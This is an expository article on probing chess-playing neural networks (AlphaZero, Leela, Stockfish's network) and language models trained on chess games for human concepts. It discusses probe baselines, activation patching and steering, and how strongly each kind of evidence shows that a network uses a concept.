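# Concept probing in chess-playing neural networks and in language models trained on chess games

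## What does it mean to find a concept in a chess network?

Concept probing is a way to find out what information is present in a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A researcher picks a concept, runs the network on many inputs for which the concept's correct value is easy to compute, and records the activations. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

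Chess suits probing unusually well because players have named and debated its concepts for centuries, chess engines contain code that computes many of them for any position, and neural networks now play far better than people do. Researchers can therefore test, on a hundred thousand positions, whether a network that learned chess by playing against itself represents anything like king safety or the bishop pair. Determining whether the network uses this information is harder, because a network can represent the danger to a king accurately and still choose its move without using that information.

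### Two kinds of network

Board-reading networks receive the position itself. The best known belongs to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It began with random play and the rules of the game, learned only from games against itself, and then went through a 100-game match with Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, without a loss. Its network is a function

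(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position, p gives a probability for each move, and v estimates the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). The usual names for these two outputs are the policy and the value. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source engine that follows the same recipe.

AlphaZero and Leela have different internal layouts, which affects what experiments are possible. In the version of AlphaZero that McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the board passes through 20 blocks of computation. Each block outputs 256 numbers for every square, or 16,384 in all, called that layer's activations. Leela's newer networks are transformers, the architecture behind language models, and they treat each of the 64 squares roughly as a language model treats a word. Every square has its own running vector,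 the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. An experimenter can therefore edit the vector for one square, such as h4, without editing the other 63. A refined version of this design, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*, added over 100 rating points to Leela and led to tournament wins over Stockfish.

During play, these engines add a tree search, which explores positions that could follow from the current one. The search uses the policy to pick moves worth exploring and the value to judge the positions it reaches, and the engine then plays the move that the search visited most often. Most probing studies leave the search out and examine a searchless network, which picks its move in a single pass. McGrath and colleagues did this to study the "intuitive" side of the program's play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead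 in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did it to study what had formed inside Leela's network, which an external search would obscure. Leela's network is strong even without search. Jenner and colleagues put its rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, measured the same network at between about 2100 and 2300, depending on the time control, with some randomness in its opening moves. The findings of such studies apply to the network, but the full engine may play a different move because the search can overrule the policy's first choice.

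Move-text models are given the moves of a game but not the board position. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained small language models on 16 million games in ordinary notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), only to predict the next character. These models have no value output, no list of legal moves and no reward for winning. AlphaZero's input includes the location of every piece, so no probe is needed to show that the network has access to it. A move-text model has to infer piece locations from the moves, so even the position of the white queen is a concept it might or might not have learned.

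### Concepts, probes and scores

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function c that gives each position a number. For the bishop pair, c is 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop and 0 otherwise. For mobility, c is a score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They took many of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves. "King safety" in these studies therefore means whatever a particular piece of code computes. When a probe does badly on such a concept, the network may lack the information, or it may weigh threats differently from the engineers who wrote Stockfish.

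A linear probe is the simplest reader that could work. Write z for the activations at one layer. The probe computes

g(z) = w · z + b

that is, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b. For a yes/no concept it passes the sum through the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to make g(z) match c on a set of positions, while the chess network itself stays frozen. With 16,384 weights to fit, the probe could latch onto accidents of the training positions, so McGrath and colleagues add a penalty that drives most of the weights to zero and take the score from positions that the probe has not met.

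Probes are kept weak because a powerful one might compute the concept itself, and its success would then tell us nothing about the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a powerful probe may even reach high accuracy by exploiting noise when the activations hold no such information. The drawback of a weak probe is that its failure means little. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure may only show that the information takes some other form. McGrath and colleagues give a chess example. Suppose that one of the 256 channels activates on the square of the opponent's queen whenever the queen can be captured. The channel holds all the information, but a probe that may use only a few weights will rely on the squares where queens usually get captured and miss the rest.

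For a graded concept such as mobility the score is r², the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

The upper sum is the probe's squared error over the test positions, and the lower sum is the squared error of always guessing the average value c̄. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 0.75 means the probe's squared error is one quarter of the error from guessing the average.

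Yes/no concepts need a different treatment because raw accuracy can be misleadingly high. If only 5% of positions contain a threat of mate, a probe that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time. McGrath and colleagues therefore balance the positions, half with the concept and half without, and rescale the accuracy a to 2a − 1. Random guessing, which is 50% accurate, then scores 0, and 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

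A network cannot add information about the position to what its input already contains, so none of these scores measures added knowledge. If one layer Z₁ depends only on the input X, and the next layer Z₂ depends only on Z₁, then Z₂ holds at most as much information about X as Z₁ does. This is the data processing inequality, written I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁). A concept is a function of the position, so the input already determines its value. This is also true when the input is move text, since a list of moves from the starting position fixes where every piece stands. McGrath and colleagues compare the situation to an encrypted photograph, which contains everything in the original but is useless to a viewer. A network can turn information that is hard to extract into information that a weighted sum can read. One player's piece count is already a plain sum over the input, so a probe can read it without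 the network. Whether there is a mate threat depends on how several pieces bear on the same few squares, so if a probe can read this from a middle layer, the earlier layers have done part of the computation.

A probe's score is therefore informative only when compared with a baseline. McGrath and colleagues fit the same probe to the raw input, to measure how much easier the network makes the concept to decode. They also fit probes to random numbers in place of a concept, to measure how well a probe can score by separating arbitrary points. Karvonen fits the same probe to an untrained copy of the model with random weights. With an untrained 16-layer model, a probe still correctly classified the contents of 74.7% of the squares, presumably because so many squares are empty or still hold the piece that started there. A concept is best called "decodable" only when the probe clearly beats baselines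 like these.

### Changing the activations

McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero, but they acknowledge that their probes measure correlation. To show that a network uses information, experimenters have to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. Changing the board is an imprecise way to do this, because altering one chess concept can alter others. In McGrath and colleagues' example, a queen shields its own king from an enemy piece, so moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Most experimenters instead change the activations directly, and they have three main methods for doing so.

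Activation patching uses two positions, one "corrupted" and one "clean". The experimenter runs the network on the corrupted position and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean position and replaces the activations at one place, perhaps a single square at a single layer, with the stored ones. The rest of the pass continues as normal. If the output shifts, the replaced activations held information about the clean position that the output depended on. The result depends heavily on the choice of corrupted position. Jenner and colleagues made small random changes to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and kept those that changed Leela's preferred move while hardly affecting a smaller, weaker network, so that the patch would target more than shallow pattern-matching.

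In an ablation, the experimenter sets the output of one component to zero, or to its average over many positions, and checks what the network then does worse. The change can be as small as a single number. Jenner and colleagues zeroed one of about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much information moves from one square to another. However, later layers may never receive a zero there in ordinary play, so the damage may come more from the unusual input than from the lost information.

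Steering pushes the activations x along a chosen vector d:

x′ = x + αd

The vector can be the probe's own weights or a difference of means, which is the average activation over inputs with the concept minus the average over inputs without it. Karvonen built a "skill" vector the second way, from 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. The experimenter also chooses the strength α. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, found in language models that as the strength increases, the effect on the target concept grows, peaks, and then shrinks as the push begins to damage the output in general. McGrath and colleagues had earlier warned that an intervention on a chess network may drive it so far from its normal states that the later computation becomes incoherent.

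Experimenters usually report the effect on a move in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the move's probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%. A fall of 1.88, the size of one effect that Jenner and colleagues measured, takes a move from 50% to 13%. The same fall takes a move from 90% to 58%, so it is still the network's first choice.

### A network with two numbers

A toy example shows how a probe and an intervention can both go wrong. Take a network whose last layer holds two numbers, u and c. Let u measure how open the centre is, and let c be 1 when White has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The network computes the log-odds of a certain pawn advance as 2u, without using c.

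A probe with weights (0, 1) decodes the bishop pair perfectly, even though the network makes no use of it. If we delete c or patch in its value from another position, the log-odds are still 2u in every position, and the network plays exactly as before.

Suppose next that White tends to have both bishops in open positions, so that u averages +0.6 when c = 1 and −0.6 when c = 0. An experimenter who wants to steer towards "bishop pair" takes the difference of means, which is

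(0.6 − (−0.6), 1 − 0) = (1.2, 1).

Adding this vector changes the log-odds from 2u to 2(u + 1.2), a rise of 2.4, which takes a pawn advance from a probability of 50% to 92%. The whole effect comes through the openness of the centre, which the vector also changes. The output does not depend on c, so the result does not show that the network uses the bishop pair when deciding whether to push the pawn. Patching the entire layer has the same problem, since copying both numbers from a position with the bishop pair into one without it also raises the log-odds by 2.4 on average.

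Some obvious checks would not reveal the mistake. In a real layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, a random vector of the same length would be nearly perpendicular to u and have almost no effect, so the bishop-pair vector would pass a comparison with random vectors. A better check is to compute the averages over positions that are equally open. The difference of means is then (0, 1), and adding it changes nothing.

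The correlation can also let a probe succeed when the network doesn't represent the concept. Suppose the network lacks c, so nothing in it is devoted to bishops, and u is normally distributed around each of its two averages with standard deviation 1. A probe that answers "both bishops" whenever u is positive will still be right about 73% of the time on balanced positions, a rescaled accuracy of 0.45. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation. Testing the probe on new positions can show that a stand-in like u is reliable, but not that the probe is using a stand-in.

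### The same failures in real networks

The two-number network is contrived, but researchers have found each of its failures elsewhere. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision model to count the objects in simple images, then probed and patched it layer by layer. In the final layers, a probe on an image patch containing an object could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet swapping the activations of a single object could change the answer from one to two, so a poor probe score doesn't prove that the information is unused.

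Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, have an explanation for why probes so often settle on directions that do nothing. Split the activations into uncorrelated directions (their principal components). The weight that a regression probe gives to each direction is then

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the direction's covariance with the concept, σ² is how much the activations vary along it, λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, with people's years of birth as the concept. The probe without a penalty predicted the years best. Yet when they moved activations along its direction from one person's value to another's, the error in the model's answer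 was 13.7, exactly what it was with no intervention at all. A penalised probe predicted worse and brought the error down to 7.1. McGrath and colleagues do penalise their probes, which is reassuring up to a point, but they use a different kind of penalty and chose its strength for prediction, whereas Emneby and colleagues chose theirs for its effect on the output.

A probe can also draw on both features that the network uses and features that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for the language model Gemma 2 into many small features. Removing features on which both the probe and the model's answer depended flipped up to 27% of the model's true/false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

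*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares steering vectors built for one task with vectors of equal length built for other tasks. In a Llama model, the matching vector had an effect of 0.824 on the study's scale, while the others had effects of at most 0.085. In a Qwen model, the matching vector scored 0.544, but three of the others scored higher, between 0.612 and 0.665. A steering effect alone therefore doesn't show that a vector is specific to its task. The same problem applies to chess concepts such as pins and forks, which seldom appear without other features that affect the choice of move.

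Allowing non-linear maps between activations and concepts makes these problems worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that an experimenter with no limit on the map can match any network to any algorithm, even when the match is tested by interventions. In the paper's experiments, such maps produced 100% agreement between an algorithm and language models with random weights. Linearity may be the wrong restriction on probes and edits, but without some such restriction even a successful intervention is not evidence that the network uses the concept.

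### Three levels of evidence

Claims about concepts in chess networks rest on evidence of very different strength, and it helps to sort them into three levels.

At the lowest level, the concept is *decoded only*, meaning that a probe beats its baselines but no intervention was tried, or none had an effect. This supports the claim that the information is present in an accessible form at the probed layer.

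Next, an *intervention changes the output*. Patching, ablating or steering activations shifts the probability of a move or the value estimate, which shows that the network uses those activations. The preferred move may still be the same, as it was when its probability fell from 90% to 58%. The effect may also come from something that merely accompanies the concept, as with the bishop pair and the open centre.

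The most demanding level is that an *intervention changes the chosen move and passes specificity controls*. A specificity control is a matched intervention on a different concept, direction or piece. Wu and colleagues set out a usable standard for language models: pushing along the target's direction must raise the target relative to a matched control concept, pushing along the control's direction must do the reverse, and random directions must do neither. In chess, a vector for forks should favour forking moves over other strong moves, and a vector for another tactic should not have the same effect. Few studies of any kind of model reach this level. According to *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), most earlier work on steering checked at best that the model remained fluent and competent, and fewer studies checked for effects on closely related properties. Such side effects are common.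 *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering one concept in a language model shifted others that should have been unrelated.

These levels draw on a distinction in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the paper separates association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (in this very case, would B have been different if A had been?), and holds that evidence for one does not justify claims about the next. Decoding is association. Both of the stronger levels are interventions, and they differ in how thoroughly the experimenter has ruled out rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence, which they attributed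 more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad experiments. "The network represents king safety" is the kind of sentence they have in mind. They would also be cautious about the most demanding level. A vector that reliably changes the move gives the experimenter a way to influence the network's behaviour, but it takes further evidence, such as the same vector working on quite different positions, to argue that the network itself uses that concept in its computation.

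A concept can also sit at the lowest level either because nobody has intervened on it or because somebody has and found no effect. Finding no effect does not show that the concept is unused, because the network may carry the same information along several routes and still use the others when one is cut.

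## Which human chess concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero?

McGrath and colleagues posted their study of AlphaZero in 2021 and published a revised version in PNAS in 2022. Their co-author Vladimir Kramnik was world champion from 2000 to 2007. They asked whether a network that had never seen a human game would represent chess using concepts people recognise, and when in training and where in the network those concepts would appear. Many human concepts could be decoded, but some could be decoded only partly and others not at all. Because the study never changed the activations, it provides only the lowest of the three levels of evidence for any concept, which is that it can be decoded.

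### The network and its training

AlphaZero's 20 blocks each add something to the activations that they receive:

z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)

Here z_d is the set of 16,384 activations at depth d, and f_d is the computation inside the next block. The input, z₀, holds the current position, several earlier positions and details such as castling rights. It contains 7,616 numbers, according to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a later study of AlphaZero. The policy and the value depend only on z₂₀, the activations after the last block.

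McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps. At each step, it learned from 4,096 recent self-play positions to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game. They saved copies of the network at many points during training so they could probe it at stages from near-beginner to finished player.

### Labels from an old engine

Many of the concepts come from Stockfish 8, which was released in 2016. It was old by the time of the study, but it was AlphaZero's opponent in the published matches, which Sadler and Regan analysed in *Game Changer*, a widely read book on AlphaZero's style. Using the same version's terms let McGrath and colleagues connect their findings to the book. A newer engine would not have helped. Sandmann and colleagues recount that Stockfish switched to a small neural network as its main evaluation in 2020, and that its developers deleted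 the handwritten evaluation function in 2023. The Stockfish team announced the removal with version 16.1.

The handwritten function adds up terms that a chess player can read:

| Term | What the code measures |
|---|---|
| Material | Total value of the pieces, with values that change as the game goes on |
| Imbalance | Bonuses for combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
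| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Attackers near the king, the pawns sheltering it, and various penalties |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, pawn advances that would attack a bigger piece, and lines along which a rook might attack |
| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops behind the front line in the centre |

Other terms cover pawn structure, passed pawns and each type of piece. The code scores most terms twice, once as if for the middlegame and once as if for the endgame, and then blends the two:

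blended score = φ · middlegame score + (1 − φ) · endgame score

where φ falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. Many terms also come in versions for the player to move, for the opponent, and for the difference between them. Sandmann and colleagues count 93 variants in all.

The 116 concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote themselves are narrower. They include whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen, whether the opponent threatens mate in one, and whether a pawn is pinned to its king (unable to move without exposing the king to check). The definitions of these concepts leave little room for argument, whereas the king safety score depends on dozens of weights that the Stockfish developers tuned for their own search.

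### Fitting the probes

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a large archive of human play. McGrath and colleagues computed every concept for every position, removed duplicates, and drew 100,000 positions for training, 30,000 for choosing settings and 30,000 for the final test. For rare yes/no concepts, balancing the two answers left fewer examples, but always at least 50,363 for training.

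For a graded concept, the probe's weights minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

The second part is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. It pushes each weight toward zero equally strongly however small the weight is, so a weight that does little to reduce the error becomes exactly zero. McGrath and colleagues chose λ by how well the resulting probe performed on positions outside its training set.

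Probing the raw input separates concepts that only look hard from those that really need the network. Whether the player to move can capture the queen does need it, as a small example with open files shows. A rook on d1 can take a queen on d8, and a rook on e1 can take a queen on e8, but neither rook can take the queen on the other file. Suppose a weighted sum gives the two rook squares weights r_d and r_e and the two queen squares weights q_d and q_e, and answers "yes" above some threshold t. It would need

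r_d + q_d > t and r_e + q_e > t,

but also

r_d + q_e ≤ t and r_e + q_d ≤ t.

The first pair must add up to more than 2t and the second pair to at most 2t, but both pairs have the same total, so no choice of weights works. If a probe is accurate on a middle layer, the blocks before that layer must have combined the rook's square with the queen's.

Probes for random numbers, the other control, had test scores of zero everywhere, at every layer and every stage of training.

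The PNAS version adds the untrained network as another baseline. A layer holds more than twice as many numbers as the input, and spreading the input over more numbers can make a concept easier to decode, even if the spreading is random. For many concepts the probes did badly on the untrained network too, so the extra numbers can't explain why they succeeded after training.

### A score for every layer and every stage

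The researchers fitted a separate probe for each concept at each layer of each saved network, then plotted each concept's scores as a surface over training step and layer. They call this a what–when–where plot. Two edges of the surface are baselines, with layer 0 showing scores for the raw input and step 0 showing scores for the untrained network. When the network learns to compute a concept, the scores are low along both edges and rise towards the middle.

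For many concepts, probe scores stay low until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then rise quickly. In a trained network, they climb over the first ten blocks or so and then level off. The timing of the rise is less informative about any one concept because almost everything about the network's play was improving at the same time. Its openings changed then too. Until about 25,000 steps, the policy spread its probability almost evenly over the possible first moves, and within the next 35,000 it settled on openings that a human player would find normal.

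### Which concepts the probes could read

The total Stockfish score is one of the concepts that can be decoded most clearly from AlphaZero. From 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe on the activations after 10 layers reaches an r² above 0.75, which means its typical error is about half the spread of the scores.

This is impressive for a network that had no contact with Stockfish during training, but the total combines several components, and Sandmann and colleagues note that material dominates it. If material accounted for three quarters of the variation in the total, a probe that read only material would score 0.75. Material is also the easiest component to read, even directly from the input. A good score for the total therefore doesn't show that the network represents every component, and certainly not that it combines them the way Stockfish does.

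The narrow tactical concepts are better evidence that the network does some computation of its own. Probes could decode whether the player to move can capture the queen, which no weighted sum over the input can get right in general. They could also decode whether the opponent threatens mate in one, and the score for this concept keeps rising through the whole network instead of levelling off halfway. Recognising a mate threat requires taking account of a move not yet played, the check it would give, and every square the king could escape to. McGrath and colleagues call this arguably a form of one-step planning. I would be more cautious, because although the activations reflect a fact about the next move, a network could learn to recognise typical mating patterns without considering moves one at a time.

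*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from probing an AlphaZero-style network for Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite edges of a board. Patterns that could win the game immediately were easiest to decode in the last layers, while patterns that mattered only in the longer run were easiest to decode in the middle layers. Mate threats in chess are also immediate, so this is consistent with their becoming steadily easier to decode in AlphaZero's later layers.

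The probes did much worse on Stockfish's "threats" term, although they could detect a threat to a queen and a threat of mate. The term combines undefended pieces, possible pawn advances and rook lines, weighted to make Stockfish win more games. A network could represent each of these ingredients and still fail the test because its activations don't contain that particular combination. As AlphaZero grew stronger during training, it first matched the Stockfish term better and later matched it worse. The network may have started with crude concepts of threats that resembled Stockfish's and then developed better ones, but the plot would look the same if it had kept Stockfish's concept and stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

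Some pawn concepts were not decodable at all. These concepts often depend on which pawns are adjacent, anywhere on the board, and a probe with few weights can't easily cover every location. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the network ignores these features or represents them square by square.

### Why some scores fall again

Material is the most basic concept in the set, yet after about 100,000 training steps it becomes harder to decode from the later layers. Imbalance is a more extreme case, because a probe can decode it from early layers but not from the last one.

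The structure of the network makes these falls more surprising than they would be elsewhere. Each block adds its output to what was there before, so a probe with weights w gives, after the next block,

w · z_{d+1} = w · z_d + w · f_d(z_d)

If a linear probe can decode a concept after one block, the concept remains decodable after the next block unless what that block adds interferes with it. When decodability falls, later blocks must have overwritten the information or added enough unrelated information in the same directions to hide it from a linear probe.

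McGrath and colleagues offer two interpretations of what the late blocks do. The blocks may be selecting the move, in which case the network no longer needs the concepts and uses the space for the decision. Or they may be computing features outside the set of human concepts. Both could be true, and the study's results can't distinguish between them. The rising score for mate threats fits the first interpretation fairly well, since a mate threat rules out most moves and matters right up to the final choice. The researchers also broke the activations into recurring patterns without using any labels, and most of the patterns in the late layers had no explanation, which supports the second interpretation.

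A fall also doesn't mean that the network has lost the information. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* looked for directions along which activations are higher when a concept is present than when it is absent. At the end of the network's shared blocks, these directions ordered new positions correctly 99% of the time for the presence of particular pieces and 76% of the time for Stockfish's terms. A meaningless direction would be right about half the time. The network evidently still represents which pieces are on the board. The single weighted total that Stockfish calls material may fade because later layers turn it into something more useful for choosing a move.

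### The queen that is about to fall

A probe's errors can be as informative as its score. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of predictions, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions, from the best probe for the total Stockfish score, which was at layer 10 of the fully trained network. In 12 of these positions, the probe's score was more favourable to White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange.

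Suppose Black's queen has just taken White's queen, and a white knight can recapture. White is a queen behind on a count of the pieces, but any player can see that the knight will recapture and the game will be roughly level. Stockfish's evaluation function scores the position roughly as if White were a queen behind, while the probe's output was closer to level.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's evaluation must account for imminent captures that Stockfish's can ignore. When Stockfish's search reaches the middle of an exchange, it continues until the captures are over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network can evaluate the position accurately only if it allows for the recapture.

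They present this as a hypothesis, and it rests on a dozen positions. Queens were likely to appear among the worst errors anyway, because no other piece changes the material count as much. The direction of the errors is harder to dismiss. The researchers trained the probe to reproduce Stockfish's naive count, so it would have scored better by ignoring the recapture. Its failure to do so suggests that the activations encoding the value of Black's queen already included a discount for the coming capture, and that the probe couldn't separate the value from the discount. This finding is more specific about AlphaZero's representation than any of the probe scores, but the researchers did not test whether the discount affects the network's own evaluation.

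### From concepts to the value output

So far nothing has connected the concepts to anything that AlphaZero does. McGrath and colleagues made one attempt at this with a second kind of regression, which predicts the network's value output v from the concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, the same range as the value.

They began with piece counts alone. Each c is the difference between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens, and dividing every weight by the pawn's weight gives piece values in pawns. These values start out meaningless but approach the conventional ones (3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen) by about 128,000 training steps. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) had already found similar values by predicting who won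 AlphaZero's games from the difference in pieces. It obtained 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. In a variant of chess where pawns may also move backwards, the same method gave a rook only 4.67, so the values depend on the rules and how the games went, not just on the pieces.

Because of the tanh, extra material counts for less when a player is already winning. If a pawn's weight were 0.2, an extra pawn would move an even position to a value of about 0.20, but an extra queen, at 9.5 pawns, would move it to about 0.96, not 1.9.

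The researchers then replaced the piece counts with six Stockfish terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each term by its standard deviation so that the weights could be compared. In the untrained network, no weight differed reliably from zero. The weights for material and space were the first to differ, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility followed only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000, around the time these concepts also became easier to decode. Imbalance got a small weight at 32,000 steps, but it soon fell back to almost zero.

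Kramnik reached a similar conclusion before seeing the other results, by comparing games between versions of the network from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, and he attributed this to the weaker version's crude grasp of material. The 64,000-step version then won 79 games against the 32,000-step version, drew 20 and lost one. He saw king safety as the main difference between these two, with the weaker version underestimating attacks against its own king and overestimating its own attacks.

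The regression weights describe how AlphaZero's value output varies with Stockfish's terms. They aren't quite enough to conclude that AlphaZero first evaluates positions by material and later adds king safety, because neither side of the regression comes from inside the network. The value is an output, and Stockfish's code computes the concepts from the board. An enormous table listing AlphaZero's value for every position would produce exactly the same weights, although it would contain no representation of material or any other concept.

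Regression weights can misstate how much a concept influences the value. For example, Stockfish has a passed-pawn term that is not among the six in the regression. Suppose the value, measured before the tanh, rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of the passed-pawn score and doesn't depend on space. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.4, an ordinary regression that includes space but omits passed pawns will give space a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even though space has no influence. A weight can also hide an influence by averaging over positions. A pair of bishops might raise the value in open positions and lower it in closed ones, and a single weight over all positions could then be near zero.

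Imbalance is the most persuasive case because it hardly helps to predict the value and can't be decoded from the last layer, where the value is computed. McGrath and colleagues conclude that these results are consistent with imbalance playing no direct role in the evaluation, which seems right. It could still play an indirect role, because a middle layer could use imbalance to compute something else and pass only that on.

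### Confounders and the pinned queen

One limit of the method that McGrath and colleagues discuss in the preprint is that a probe can detect a confounder instead of the concept, such as an open centre instead of the bishop pair. Positions with a mate threat, for example, usually have queens on the board and several pieces close to a king. The comparison with the raw input exposes the first confounder, because a weighted sum of the input can detect a queen. It doesn't expose the second if the network has to compute which squares around the king are under attack. A probe could then beat every baseline by detecting pieces near the king, even if the network had no representation of mate.

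It can be impossible to isolate a chess concept by comparing positions that differ only in that concept, because such positions may not exist. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a queen on e4, Black has a protected rook on e8, and the rest of the file is empty. The rook attacks the queen, and the queen shields the king. To measure how much the attack on the queen matters, an experimenter would have to remove it without changing anything else. Moving the queen to d3 ends the attack but puts White in check. Removing the rook ends the attack but changes the material balance by about five pawns. Adding a white pawn on e6 blocks the rook but changes the pawn count, the pawn structure and both sides' mobility. The rules of chess tie these concepts together, so a larger or better-chosen set of positions won't separate them.

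Editing the activations could in principle get around this, because the rules of chess don't prevent an experimenter from changing how the network represents the queen without changing how it represents the king. McGrath and colleagues decided against it, partly because they feared it would make the later computation incoherent. In the PNAS version, they add that the causal methods then available require a diagram of which concepts influence which, and that a wrong diagram would misrepresent the mechanism. In the pinned queen example, the attack, the pin and the danger to the king all follow from where one rook stands, and it isn't obvious how the diagram should connect them.

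Lovering and colleagues were in a similar position with Hex, but they also tested behaviour. They built boards on which a player who failed to exploit a given pattern would lose, and by the end of training their network could exploit all the helpful patterns they tested. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether misreading a pattern on a particular board led to the wrong move there.

McGrath and colleagues avoided editing AlphaZero's activations, and outside researchers couldn't do so because the team did not release the network's weights. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* later pushed the activations along vectors for strategic themes and found that this could help the network solve more puzzles on those themes.

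## How much do probe results depend on the network, the positions and the probe?

McGrath and colleagues studied one network, using positions from human games and one kind of linear probe. Any of these choices could have affected their results. AlphaZero's weights are private, so other researchers have had to vary these choices on different networks. They could decode human concepts from every chess network they tried. Individual probe scores are much less reliable, and several conclusions drawn from them look weaker given the comparisons that are missing.

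### Stockfish and the human imitators

Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed the neural evaluation in Stockfish 14.1, which still included the older handwritten evaluation. They could therefore compute both evaluations, and every handwritten term, for the same 100,000 positions. They fitted linear probes to the network's input and to its activations after the first layer. Every concept was easier to decode from the activations than from the input. The probe score for "winnable", a term that scales down the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win, rose more than fourfold, while the score for space barely rose.

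It is not obvious how much of this rise reflects computation by the network. If a layer is purely linear, h = Wx + b, then a linear probe on its output is

w · h = (Wᵀw) · x + w · b

which is just another linear probe on the input x. Such a layer can't make anything newly readable by a weighted sum. It can still raise a probe's test score by pooling tens of thousands of input features into fewer numbers, which makes good weights easier to find from a limited sample. Stockfish's network also clips its activations, which is a non-linear step, so some real computation may be involved. Pálsson and Björnsson later moved their probes one layer deeper, because information from the input is still so accessible after a single linear layer.

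King safety and threats, as the handwritten code defines them, matched the network's activations poorly. The researchers conclude that the network has found a better way to assess king safety. They inspected positions in which the handwritten function and the network gave a clear advantage to opposite sides. The handwritten function often overrated the chance to attack a king immediately with a rook or queen, and the network was more realistic. The researchers picked these examples by hand and give no counts, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Still, it makes the same explanation for AlphaZero's low scores on "threats" more plausible.

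Results on the same positions suggested that Stockfish's network can recognise forks and promotion threats without any search. It has no policy output, so a network evidently doesn't have to learn to choose moves in order to recognise threats. This is a reason to be cautious about describing the mate threats that can be decoded from AlphaZero as planning.

The 2023 paper leaves it unclear how much of the network's evaluation the handwritten terms can explain. According to its text, a weighted sum of the terms explains less than half of the variation. The paper also divides the explained variation among the terms using Shapley values, which average a term's contribution over all combinations of the others. These values should add up to the explained share, but they add up to about 0.75. On either figure, at least about a quarter of the variation is unexplained.

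Other networks learn to predict human moves, including mistakes. *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines* applies the methods of the AlphaZero work to networks that imitate players of different skill levels. Human concepts can be decoded from these networks too, so they aren't unique to networks trained by self-play. Simple concepts are easiest to decode in early layers and complex ones in later layers. AlphaZero showed a similar pattern, with material becoming harder to decode in deeper layers and mate threats becoming easier. Many concepts are also easier to decode from networks that imitate stronger players.

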